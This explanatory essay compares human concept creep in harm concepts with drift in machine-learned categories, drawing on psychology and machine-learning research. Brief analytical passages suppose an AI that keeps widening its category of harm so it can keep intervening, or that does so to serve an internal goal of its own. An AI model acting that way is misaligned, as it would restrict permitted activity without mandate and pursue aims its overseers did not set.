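# Disanalogies between human concept creep and drift in machine-learned categories

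## What is concept creep, and what is drift in a learned category?

Concept creep is the gradual widening of how people use concepts related to harm. The term comes from psychology. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) examined six of the field's concepts (abuse, bullying, mental disorder, trauma, addiction and prejudice) and argued that all of them had come to cover a much broader range of cases.

A learned category is the set of inputs that a trained model assigns to a label, such as the messages that a social network's filter marks as bullying. Category drift is a change in that set while the system is in use. Drift can go in any direction and have any cause, whereas concept creep is by definition an expansion of harm-related concepts. Drift in a bullying filter therefore does not necessarily resemble what Haslam described.

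### The case of bullying

The Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus first defined bullying systematically in the 1970s, in his work on children in schools. According to an article in The Conversation, he counted aggression as bullying only if it was intentional, repeated, and committed by someone more powerful than the victim. An angry shove between two equally strong boys did not meet this definition.

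Concepts can widen from such a starting point in two directions. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of cases, and vertical creep extends it to milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes both for "bullying". The concept spread horizontally to the behaviour of adults at work, shunning and other forms of exclusion, and intimidation online. It spread vertically to acts that are unintentional, happen only once, or target people of equal or higher standing. The two kinds of creep often occur together. For example, some people would now call it bullying if an office worker once forgot to invite a colleague to lunch, though this meets none of Olweus's criteria.

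According to *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, a paper on the broadening of social concepts, Haslam's case study also found that the victim's perception of events has become decisive. This lowers the threshold, but it also makes part of the criterion depend on the recipient's perception rather than the behaviour, and a filter cannot check that perception because it has only the text of the message.

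The Conversation's article tracks "bullying" in Google's database of scanned books, where the word appeared more than three times as often in 2005 as in 1990, and "workplace bullying" was almost unknown before 1990. The rise in "bullying" shows more attention, not necessarily a broader concept, since people may just be talking more about the same acts. The spread of "workplace bullying" is better evidence that the concept widened, because the phrase describes a new kind of case. Haslam and colleagues also cite an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that some harm concepts had broadened. For example, "addiction" became less tied to substances and more to behaviours such as gaming.

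Creep is not universal, however. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, expected both words to have drifted towards milder cases. They took the words within five places of "anxiety" or "depression" in two large collections of text, scored each for how unpleasant and intense readers find it, and tracked the yearly average from 1970 to 2018. The average rose in both collections. They suggest that writers had come to frame the two conditions more clinically, and note that a concept that sheds its milder cases has, in Haslam's terms, contracted rather than crept. So creep has to be shown for each concept, and nobody can assume it in a machine's categories just because they concern harm.

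### How a classifier learns a category

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. To build one for bullying, developers collect messages and have people label each with a 1 (bullying) or a 0 (not bullying). The model is a mathematical function that turns any message x into a score s(x) between 0 and 1, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the scores don't indicate whether a message is bullying.

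Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is, and this is the loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual label. Suppose a message labelled as bullying gets a score of 0.62. Its loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. Had the annotator labelled the same message harmless, the model would have given the actual label a probability of only 0.38, and the loss would be about 0.97. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all n labelled examples small:

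average loss = (1/n) × [loss(s(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(s(xₙ), yₙ)]

It does so by gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm computes how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over small batches of examples, thousands or millions of times. In the most common set-up, the model squashes a raw output into a score between 0 and 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to that raw output is s − y, the score minus the label. For the message above, the slope is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38, so the step pushes its score up. With the opposite label, the slope would be +0.62 and the step would push the score down. An annotator's reasons for a label, whether compassion, politics or fatigue, affect the weights only through the label itself, 1 or 0.

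A classifier usually makes yes-or-no decisions by comparing a score with a threshold (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*). At a threshold of 0.5, the message with a score of 0.62 counts as bullying, and at 0.7 it does not. The threshold sets the decision boundary, the line between inputs that receive the label and inputs that do not. Whoever runs the system can move this boundary by changing the threshold, without changing the model's weights.

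A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, can do the same job without separate training on bullying examples. The operator gives it a written definition and the message, and asks for a verdict. The score is now s(x; d, c), where x is the message, d is the definition, and c is the rest of the context, including earlier messages in the conversation, worked examples, and the model's own previous verdicts. Removing the word "repeated" from the definition may lead the model to count single insults as bullying, even though its weights haven't changed. Some dependence on context is desirable, since a tenth identical message from the same sender is evidence of repetition. It would be less desirable for the model to judge a mild insult acceptable after a run of death threats but bullying after a run of birthday greetings.

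### What holds a learned category still

Suppose now that the weights, the threshold t, the definition and the context all stay fixed. The learned category is then

{ x : s(x; d, c) ≥ t }

and nothing in that expression refers to the date, to how many messages the system has already judged, or to how many of them were harmful. A message that falls inside the set on the first day falls inside it on the last. The web edition of the same textbook, in the chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, has a homely case: a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door, installs in a customer's home and never updates again. If the neighbourhood's cats moved away, the door would not begin to admit foxes. It would open less often, and a larger share of its openings might be mistakes, but the set of animals it admits would be the same.

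People differ in this respect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that when clear instances of a category became rare, participants began to count borderline ones as members.

A frozen model may still give different verdicts on the same borderline message, because operators often set language models to generate words partly at random. This variation is not drift, since the probability of each verdict stays fixed.

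For the category to change, then, at least one of four things has to change:

- the weights, through retraining from scratch, through a few further update steps on new data, or because a supplier swaps in a newer model;
- the threshold;
- the written definition;
- the context in which the model reads the item.

People change a model's weights, thresholds and definitions deliberately, either directly or through a schedule they set up. The model's context can differ from one item to the next without anyone deciding to change it, and is the closest thing a frozen model has to a human judge's recent experience.

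### Changes in the cases, in their prevalence, and in the correct label

So far this concerns the model, but the world it classifies may also change, and machine learning has its own terms for that. Let X be the input and Y the correct label.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, teenagers move from full sentences to memes, and a bullying filter receives messages unlike any in its training data. In label shift, which González and colleagues call prior probability shift, a category becomes more or less common but its members look the same as before. A campaign in schools might halve the amount of bullying without changing what bullying messages look like. In concept shift, the relation between input and correct label, written P(Y | X), changes. If a school no longer requires repetition for something to count as bullying, a single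 insult that was correctly labelled 0 last year is the same insult today, but its correct label is now 1.

Both literatures discuss concept shift, sometimes with similar examples. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and mental disorder is one of Haslam's six concepts. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a hypothetical model that predicts whether flu patients will recover or suffer "complications", after which doctors begin to count further outcomes as complications. In Haslam's terms that would be horizontal creep. Vertical creep involves moving a cut-off. González and colleagues observe that doing this on a continuous scale changes the concept of a positive case without changing the cases themselves. Among the 7.8 million Amazon book reviews in their data, 9.3 per cent are bad if only one-star reviews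 count as bad. The share rises to 16.4 per cent if two-star reviews also count, and to 25.8 per cent if three-star reviews do too.

Changes in a category's prevalence and changes in its definition are harder to separate in practice than in theory. González and colleagues point out that label shift also alters P(Y | X), because the chance that an ambiguous item belongs to a category depends partly on how common the category is. A change in P(Y | X) therefore doesn't prove that people have redefined the category. Showing that requires examining the rule they use to assign labels.

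The terms are also confusing, because many authors call concept shift "concept drift", which sounds like drift in the model. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds to the confusion by repeating a definition of a concept as the function an algorithm has learned, then defining concept shift as a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The learned function and that relation can change separately. In medicine, the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, and so changed which patients count as having sepsis. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, call this a definition-level shift and warn that models may stay "time-locked" to the old standard. The correct labels have then changed while the model has stayed the same. González and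 colleagues place the cause outside the learning procedure, since a model can follow a changed concept only through further learning, for instance on newly labelled examples.

### Why compare them, and where to look for a cause

Levari and colleagues open their article by noting that software developers worry about feature creep, project managers about scope creep, and military commanders about mission creep, the unintended expansion of a campaign's objectives. Levari and colleagues add that abstract concepts can creep too, and they are concerned with those that should stay fixed. A shopper may well accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

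A classifier with fixed weights looks like the ideal officer, but the organisations that run classifiers sometimes change the weights. The worry about mission creep also applies to any AI system charged with preventing harm. If its category of harm widened as serious harm declined, its success would never appear in its own counts, and it would keep finding reasons to intervene. Whether that can happen depends on what causes the widening in people and whether anything in a machine could have the same effect.

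Comparing the statistics before and after does not identify the cause of drift, because the same change in the statistics can have several causes, each requiring a different repair. Butler and colleagues give an invented example in which a sepsis model fails after it is moved from one hospital to another. The investigators see that the input data differ and reweight them, but this helps little. The real cause is that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

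If a bullying filter now flags an act of shunning it would have passed five years ago, the cause could lie in the learner, the labels or the organisation that trains and deploys the system. The learner includes the loss, the update rule and the way the trained network responds to context. The labels reflect the judgement of the people or earlier models that supplied them. The organisation writes the definition, sets the threshold, chooses which examples to collect and decides when to retrain. A researcher can find the cause by holding two of these fixed and varying the third. If annotators following the same written guide now mark shunning as bullying, and a model trained on their old labels would still pass it, the cause is in the labels. If the old weights flag the message under the new threshold, the cause is in the organisation. The cause is in the learner only if the category widens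 while the labels, threshold, definition and choice of data stay the same.

Real cases will often be mixed. Butler and colleagues remark that in healthcare several kinds of shift at once are more common than one alone, and an organisation that loosens its definition will usually also send its annotators a new guide. One kind of change can also cause another. Public concern about exclusion may lead a company to rewrite its policy, which changes the labels, and gradient descent then fits the new labels as closely as it fitted the old ones.

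## What drives concept creep in people?

Haslam looked for a shared explanation involving harm because all six of his concepts describe ways of harming people or of being harmed. As Haslam and McGrath (2020) note in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma*, the growth of each concept could also be explained separately, with the spread of "mental disorder" attributed to medicalization, that of "bullying" to a culture of fear, and that of "prejudice" to political correctness. According to *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* by Harper, Purser and Baguley, Haslam thought a good explanation had to show why concepts expand rather than shrink, why only negative ones do so, and why they take in both milder cases and new kinds of case.

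### Sensitivity to harm and a liberal moral agenda

Haslam attributes concept creep mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm in Western cultures. People who care more about harm object to acts that others let pass, which lowers the threshold for calling something bullying or abuse. They also recognise harm where nobody looked for it before. He added that this partly reflects a liberal moral agenda, since caring for the vulnerable is especially important to progressives. In a commentary, *Why Concepts Creep to the Left* (2016), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that creep has mainly affected concepts that matter to the left, and connected it with the growing hostility between supporters of opposing parties.

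Some of the evidence comes from changes in moral vocabulary. Haslam and McGrath describe a study that tracked words for five kinds of moral concern in Google's scanned books from 1900 to 2007. Only the vocabulary of harm, with words such as "compassion", "safety" and "suffer", changed in the way that Haslam's explanation requires. Its use declined gradually for most of the century, apart from small rises during the two world wars, and then climbed steeply from about 1980. The timing fits, since harm concepts in psychology abstracts broadened most between the 1980s and the 1990s. However, the timing doesn't show which change came first. Greater concern may have widened the concepts, but wider concepts would also have given authors more occasions to write about suffering.

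### Who has broad concepts of harm?

If sensitivity to harm broadens concepts, people who care more about harm should have broader ones. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, made a questionnaire that can test this. They wrote 66 short stories about possible cases of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, tried them on 350 American online workers, and kept the best ten for each concept. In one story, a woman sees two African American men walking towards her in a shopping mall and, without realising it, clutches her purse and walks faster. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree that this is an example of prejudice. In a story about trauma, a fifteen-year-old finds it hard to make friends after his family moves to another state. A higher average rating means a person has broader concepts.

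People with a broad concept of bullying also tended to have broad concepts of prejudice, trauma and mental disorder. This supports the idea that the concepts have something in common, especially as bullying and mental disorder share little apart from harm.

McGrath and Haslam then gave the scale, along with measures of morality, personality and politics, to two more groups: 301 American online workers and 339 psychology undergraduates. About half of the undergraduates identified as Asian and a third as Anglo-Australian. The table gives the correlations with concept breadth, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

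| Measure | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Treating harm as central to morality | 0.44 | not measured |
| Political liberalism | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Empathic concern (sympathy for others) | not measured | 0.21 |
| Negative emotionality (proneness to anxiety and distress) | not measured | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity to injustice against others | 0.18 | not measured |
| Sensitivity to injustice against oneself | 0.03 (not significant) | not measured |
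| Seeing things from another person's perspective | not measured | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Breadth of concepts unrelated to harm | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| Age | −0.10 (not significant) | not analysed |

These correlations are weak to moderate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so harm-based morality accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in breadth among the online workers. Liberalism accounts for 16 per cent in that group but less than 3 per cent among the students. When McGrath and Haslam entered the significant measures into one statistical model, liberalism still predicted breadth among the workers but not among the students. They suggest that, among the students, liberalism overlapped with other signs of concern for people's wellbeing.

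The respondents with broad concepts of harm did not consistently apply other categories broadly. McGrath and Haslam also asked questions such as "Is yeast an animal?" and "Is chess a sport?". Among the workers, people who said yes more often had slightly broader concepts of harm, but among the students they had slightly narrower ones.

These are all correlations between people at one moment, so they do not show what caused a change over decades. Differences in height between adults within a country are mostly genetic, yet average height rose over the last century mostly because of better food and health. Similarly, liberals may have broader concepts than conservatives today even if some other influence widened everyone's concepts. The causal direction is also uncertain, since coming to see more behaviour as harmful may make someone more liberal.

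If people learned their concepts when young and kept them, older people would have narrower concepts, and concepts would broaden across society as younger generations replaced older ones. McGrath and Haslam expected older people to have narrower concepts but did not find this among online workers aged 19 to 74. They suggest that people may update their concepts throughout life as norms change. They also warn that a 65-year-old who does paid tasks online may differ from most people of that age, so the question needs a more representative sample.

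### Conservatives and their own concepts

Haslam took his six concepts from psychology, and most of them concern care for people who suffer or are mistreated. This choice could partly explain why creep appears to move leftward. Harper and colleagues added three concepts that they expected to matter more to conservatives: sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility. They asked 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021 to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how well various examples fitted each concept.

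In both countries, people with stronger liberal convictions gave higher ratings for prejudice, bullying and trauma, and people with stronger conservative convictions gave higher ratings for the other three. The difference was larger among Americans. A one-point move towards the conservative end of the conviction scale lowered ratings for the liberal concepts by about 9 points and raised ratings for the conservative concepts by about as much. The median American liberal gave a rating of 30, and the median conservative 61, when asked whether disruptive activism, such as protesters occupying a national museum, counts as terrorism.

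There were exceptions. Strong liberals tended to have the broader concept of political violence as a form of terrorism. British conservatives were more willing than liberals to call common misfortunes, such as a break-up or a smashed phone, traumatic, with a median rating of 48 compared with 35 for liberals.

Harper and colleagues mention several possible motives. Members of a political group may stretch a concept to fit awkward cases because they want a shared and consistent view of the world. Some may also engage in moral grandstanding, or taking a moral position to impress others, which can lead them to find moral problems where there are none. Harper and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked grandstanding to how strongly people held their ideology, not to whether it was left or right.

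It is less clear that the conservative concepts have crept. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that they measured breadth at one time, not growth. A conservative who counts gay sex as deviant may be keeping an old, broad concept rather than widening a narrow one. Personal responsibility is also a weaker comparison than terrorism because it is not a concept of harm in Haslam's sense. The questions asked how far people such as refugees or bankrupts were responsible for their own situation. Still, the results show that the link between politics and breadth is not unique to liberals, which weakens the case that liberal morality is the specific cause of concept creep. A more general explanation is that people define concepts more broadly when those concepts are central to their own ideology.

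### Vulnerability, rights movements and falling violence

Haslam drew on the sociologist Frank Furedi's idea that Western culture has become preoccupied with vulnerability and risk. Furedi argues that people increasingly see human beings, including themselves, as fragile, which is different from being concerned for others, and that victimhood has acquired a kind of sacred status. Results from the scale give this idea only mixed support. People who readily feel that others treat them unfairly did not have broader concepts in the 2020 study, although they did in an earlier study that used a preliminary version of the scale. People prone to anxiety did have somewhat broader concepts. The lack of a link between age and concept breadth also counts against the popular version of the argument, which blames a fragile younger generation.

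One further explanation, which Haslam got from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that the rights movements of the 1960s made people object to treatment they had previously tolerated. McGrath and Haslam found that women had somewhat broader concepts than men in both of their later samples, and they speculate that women's growing prominence in public life over the past fifty years may also have contributed. This is plausible, but they are inferring a historical change from a difference between people.

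The other explanation is that violence has declined. Haslam and colleagues give the example of racism: as violent bigotry became less common, psychologists began to include subtler "modern", "aversive" and "implicit" forms of prejudice. Levari's experiments on prevalence-induced concept change suggest that people may adjust their judgements simply because serious cases become rare, without becoming more compassionate. The historical evidence is much thinner than the experimental evidence. Pinker describes a long decline in violence, but the vocabulary of harm began its steep rise only around 1980, so the decline alone cannot explain the timing. A better test would compare, for each concept, how quickly serious cases became rarer with how quickly the concept widened.

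### Deliberate widening and the spread of successful concepts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that some creep is deliberate, whereas the explanations so far treat it as unintended. He attributes this deliberate creep to "opprobrium entrepreneurs", political actors who redefine a concept so that its stigma attaches to behaviour that people used to tolerate. They need a concept that already carries strong disapproval and an audience willing to accept the new use.

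People on either side of politics can widen a concept on purpose. Persuasion's *when words lose their meanings* applies the term concept creep to "critical race theory" in the United States, where opponents on the right purposely stretched the phrase. According to the article, many of the resulting state laws restrict far more than even a very broad understanding of the theory would cover. Commercial interests may matter too. Haslam and colleagues note that research on the growing reach of psychiatry partly attributes it to the professions, consumer organisations, and the pharmaceutical and insurance industries. These cases show that people sometimes widen concepts on purpose, but not how much of the overall change is deliberate.

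Concepts useful in one field can also spread to others without anyone campaigning for it. In *The Cultural Dynamics of Concept Creep*, Haslam, Vylomova and colleagues (2021) distinguish the distant cultural causes of creep from psychology's more immediate role in developing and spreading wider concepts. "Bullying", for example, spread from schools to workplaces. "Trauma" has broadened further. Haslam and McGrath quote a German pathologist who in 1884 defined it as an external attack that forcibly altered the body. Physicians such as Sigmund Freud and Pierre Janet then extended it by analogy to psychological injury. A US government mental health agency now includes any "set of circumstances" that a person experiences as emotionally harmful.

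A word's frequency and breadth of meaning can reinforce each other. Haslam and McGrath cite research in computational linguistics showing that frequently used words tend to acquire more senses, and that words with more senses tend to be used more. In psychology abstracts, "trauma" was almost 25 times as frequent in 2018 as in the 1970s, and Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that this growth helped broaden its meaning. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (Pisl, Bucur and Podina, 2025) describes another possible cycle, in which high estimates of mental illness lead to awareness campaigns, the campaigns encourage people to interpret ordinary distress as illness, and the estimates rise again.

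This kind of spread explains how a wider concept reaches new users, but not why harm concepts in particular widen, since any popular word can acquire new senses.

### Measuring creep in large collections of text

Researchers need a way to measure breadth before they can test causes against history. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, take up to 50 sentences containing a word from each five-year period. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The breadth of the word is then the average distance between pairs of sentences:

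breadth = average of (1 − cos(u, v)) over all pairs of sentence vectors u and v

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a word that always appears in similar sentences has a breadth near 0. Baes and colleagues repeat the sampling ten times to reduce noise and treat a rise in breadth as horizontal creep. Earlier studies of academic psychology used vectors for words instead of sentences and found such broadening for "bullying", "trauma" and "addiction". However, the method measures the variety of contexts in which a word appears, not which acts people would accept as bullying.

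Researchers usually measure vertical creep by scoring the severity of the words near a term, as Xiao and colleagues did. Baes and colleagues also propose counting how often adjectives such as "severe" or "devastating" come before the term, reasoning that writers add them when the term alone has lost force. They describe the findings on vertical creep as mixed across anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma. In psychology abstracts, the words around "trauma" became milder, as the theory predicts, but those around "anxiety" and "depression" did not.

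Part of the reason may be that writers increasingly mention anxiety and depression together. "Depression" was not among the ten most common neighbours of "anxiety" in psychology abstracts in the 1970s, but it was the most common in the 1980s. On the severity scale, which runs from 2 to 18, "depression" scored 11.8, while the average neighbour of "anxiety" scored 7.9. Xiao and colleagues accept that people might be using both words for milder feelings but describing those feelings in more clinical language. The surrounding words could then score higher even as the threshold for using the two terms fell.

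Pisl and colleagues examined this further in the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The words around "depression" became more severe, but they found no significant change for "anxiety" or "trauma". The rise for "depression" was no longer significant after they accounted for how closely each passage resembled writing about mental health. Apparently, writers were using the word more often in discussions of mental health, where the language is more severe anyway, and had not come to regard depression as worse.

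In the same study, Pisl and colleagues found a small decline in severity when they combined the names of specific disorders, such as schizophrenia and anorexia. This looks like vertical creep, but it could reflect a change in which disorders the newspaper mentions, without any of the names changing in meaning. When they checked the 19 most common names separately, 18 showed no trend and one rose in severity.

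Research on psychiatric diagnosis avoids this problem because it can change the diagnostic criteria while keeping the patients the same. Haslam and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American handbook. The criteria did not loosen overall between the 1980 and 2013 editions, although some diagnoses expanded, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Haslam and colleagues suggest that psychiatry's reach may have grown more by adding new disorders than by lowering the thresholds for old ones.

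These results complicate the theory because a general rise in sensitivity to harm should lower thresholds for most harm concepts at about the same time, yet the evidence is considerably stronger for horizontal creep than for vertical creep. Either sensitivity affects some concepts much more than others, or measures based on neighbouring words often miss the change.

### Moral awareness or oversensitivity?

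McGrath and Haslam describe two popular interpretations of the growing attention to harm. One, more common on the left, is that society is finally recognising mistreatment it used to ignore. The other, more common on the right, is that people have become oversensitive and too ready to see themselves as victims.

Their own results mostly favour the first as a description of who has broad concepts. Breadth was related to sympathy and to concern about injustice to others, but not to concern about injustice to oneself. The correlation with negative emotionality partly supports the second. The two are compatible, since a person can be both compassionate and anxious.

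The same finding can often support either a positive or a negative view of concept creep. Haslam and colleagues report that people with broader concepts of mental illness had more favourable attitudes to seeking professional help. One can welcome this as removing a barrier to treatment or worry that it encourages unnecessary treatment. People's politics do not always predict which view they take. Liberals are generally more sympathetic to wider concepts of prejudice and abuse, yet much of the criticism of expanding psychiatric diagnosis has come from the left, where critics blame drug companies or oppressive political forces. Whether a particular extension is a mistake depends on the cases it adds, not on the motives or personality of those who accept it.

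The table sets out what each proposed cause requires and how well the evidence supports it as an explanation of change over time.

| Proposed cause | What it requires of people or society | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growing sensitivity to harm (Haslam) | People come to care more about harm and object to milder or unfamiliar forms of it | Moderate: harm vocabulary rose at the right time and harm-based morality goes with broader concepts, but vertical creep is inconsistent |
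| Liberal moral agenda (Haslam, Haidt) | People hold political values centred on care and protection, and these values gain influence | Weak to moderate: liberals have broader concepts of prejudice and bullying, but the size of the link varies |
| Attachment to any ideology (Harper and colleagues) | People belong to political groups and have a stake in the groups' central concepts | Moderate for differences between people, weak for change over time |
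| Preoccupation with vulnerability (Furedi) | A culture regards people as fragile and gives victims special standing | Weak: broad concepts go with anxiety, but not consistently with concern about injustice to oneself |
| Rights movements (Pinker) | Campaigners challenge accepted treatment and the public changes its norms | Weak: historically plausible, with little direct testing |
| Falling violence (Pinker) | Serious cases become rare and people adjust their judgements | Good experimental evidence for the adjustment, weak evidence that it caused the historical change |
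| Opprobrium entrepreneurs (Sunstein) | Someone has a motive to redefine a concept and an audience accepts the new use | Individual examples only |
| Spread of successful concepts (Haslam and colleagues) | Communities borrow one another's vocabulary | Fairly strong that it happens, but it does not explain why harm concepts in particular widen |

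## Can a trained classifier have moral motives or group loyalties?

Most of these causes involve people who want something. Someone who starts to count the silent treatment as "abuse" may gain protection for a group they care about, standing among political allies, or a consistent view of themselves as someone who takes suffering seriously. Even a gain they are unaware of acts as a motive if it affects how they use the word.

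### The argument from the loss function

A bullying filter seems to have nothing comparable to gain, because of the way it learns. The argument has five steps:

1. A motive to widen a category requires that a wider category brings some benefit, and that the prospect of this benefit affects how the category's user applies it.
2. Gradient descent changes a weight only according to the slope of the loss on the training examples.
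3. The loss on an example depends on the model's score and the label. It has no term for how many messages the model flags, whom a flag protects, or what anyone thinks of the model.
4. A wider category therefore lowers the loss only if the labels favour it.
5. So gradient descent has no tendency to widen a category unless the labels, or something else that developers add to the loss, reward widening.

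If the model's score for a message in which pupils agree not to sit with a classmate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the message crosses the 0.5 threshold and enters the category. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.92 if the message's label is 0, but falls from 1.61 to 0.51 if the label is 1.

Annotators often disagree about such messages. If a share p of them choose 1 and developers train on all the individual labels, the average loss for the message is

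−p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw output is s − p, where s is the model's score and p is the share of annotators who call a message bullying. The slope is zero when s = p, so training pulls the score towards that share. If the share rises from 30 to 60 per cent between training runs, the score moves from about 0.3 to about 0.6 and the message enters the category. Many developers train instead on the majority label, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the share passes one half.

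A classifier's category can still widen without any reward for widening it. The loss constrains scores on the training examples much more tightly than scores on unfamiliar messages, so a model may flag a new form of teasing that no annotator has judged. However, the loss does not favour this error over failing to flag a message that the model should flag.

The argument also has a more serious gap. It describes the update rule, but the trained network may have properties that the rule lacks. Natural selection has no goals either, yet it produced animals that have them. A network trained on large amounts of human writing, or on tasks that require planning, might also act on goals.

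For this reason, it helps to distinguish imitated motives from operative ones. An imitated motive is a pattern in a model's outputs that resembles the work of a motivated person and comes from the training data or the prompt. An operative motive is a goal of the system itself that leads it to widen a category because doing so serves the goal. An operative motive could keep widening the category for as long as that served the goal, while an imitated motive widens it only as far as the data or the prompt does.

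### How annotators' attitudes enter the labels

Human motives may get into a classifier through its labels, which come from people. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested how much annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained anti-Black statements, five contained swearing that was not aimed at any group, and five were harmless and written in African American English. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs. The table gives the correlations between these beliefs and ratings of the anti-Black posts.

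| Annotator's attitude | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality or resenting minorities) | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Some of these relationships are strong for research on attitudes. Racist beliefs, for example, account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings. The results for altruism and empathy agree with McGrath and Haslam's finding that sympathetic people have somewhat broader concepts of harm. The concern for others that Haslam thinks drives concept creep therefore correlates with the kind of ratings that toxicity classifiers learn from.

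The effects look smaller in conditions closer to ordinary data collection. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post. The regression coefficient for racist beliefs was −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. These coefficients are not directly comparable with the correlations in the table, also because the second study used only one question per attitude. Still, most of the other attitudes no longer had a significant effect on ratings of anti-Black posts.

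Which annotators have the broader concept also depends on the kind of post. In the second study, conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in their ratings of anti-Black posts, but conservatives rated posts in African American English as more racist. In the first, people with traditional values found swearing more offensive. Similarly, Harper and colleagues found that conservatives had broader concepts of terrorism and sexual deviance. A change in the mix of annotators could therefore widen one part of a "toxic" category and narrow another.

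*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 toxicity ratings from 828 Americans on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Half of the ratings for each post came from members of the group concerned and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often, although group loyalty might lead members to see more toxicity in posts about their own group. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings only to posts about Asian people.

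That is hard to explain as people defending their own side. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that greater sensitivity towards some groups in the United States may lead outsiders to overestimate harm. But annotators had to say whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders were guessing at other people's reactions. They may have guessed wrongly without having a broader concept of toxicity.

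### Are these effects of identity or of individual judgement?

Some apparent differences between groups may come from a few unusually harsh or lenient individuals. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined this in four datasets of harmful language, with more than 205,000 labels by over 8,000 annotators. Their statistical model gave each annotator and text its own baseline, so that one person who rates everything harshly would not make their whole age group look harsh. It also shrank small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero.

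Most demographic effects then disappeared. In a dataset of offensive Reddit comments, none of the annotators' characteristics had a clear effect on its own, although an earlier analysis of the same comments had found demographic differences. Maurer and colleagues split another dataset into two halves with different annotators. The only characteristic with a clear effect in both halves was the importance a person gives to protecting the vulnerable from harm, which psychologists call the moral value of care.

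This is notable because care is the value behind Haslam's main explanation of concept creep. But the result comes from one dataset, and such a cautious method can miss modest effects.

Identity seems to matter more in combination with other factors. In a hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that among strong conservatives, older people gave lower ratings than younger people, but the reverse was true among strong liberals. Women also seemed to rate texts containing slurs about prostitution more severely. In the largest dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether annotators thought a comment should be removed and whether they minded seeing it. Both judgments are so close to a toxicity rating that they explain little about why people differ.

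By contrast, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that annotators' ethnicity and gender are consistent sources of polarised toxicity labels. The two results may be compatible, because polarisation is disagreement over particular posts. If a group rates some posts higher than everyone else does and others lower, its average rating can still be close to everyone else's.

### From the labels to the trained model

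Differences between annotators can carry over into the models trained on their labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained models on the same texts, labeled by different groups of annotators. The models' performance differed significantly according to the annotators' first language, age and education. Since the texts were the same, these differences must have come from the labels.

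Evidence from a commercial system is weaker. Sap and colleagues compared scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, with the ratings in their second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot, and it cannot show whether the people who labelled Perspective's training data held such beliefs.

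Developers can also choose whose judgement a model learns. Suvarna and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on ratings by members of the groups concerned. On held-out posts rated by such members, it did 5.5 per cent better than a much more general OpenAI model. That is expected, since the model was trained and tested on the same kind of label, and it shows how readily a learned category matches the judgement of the people who supply its labels.

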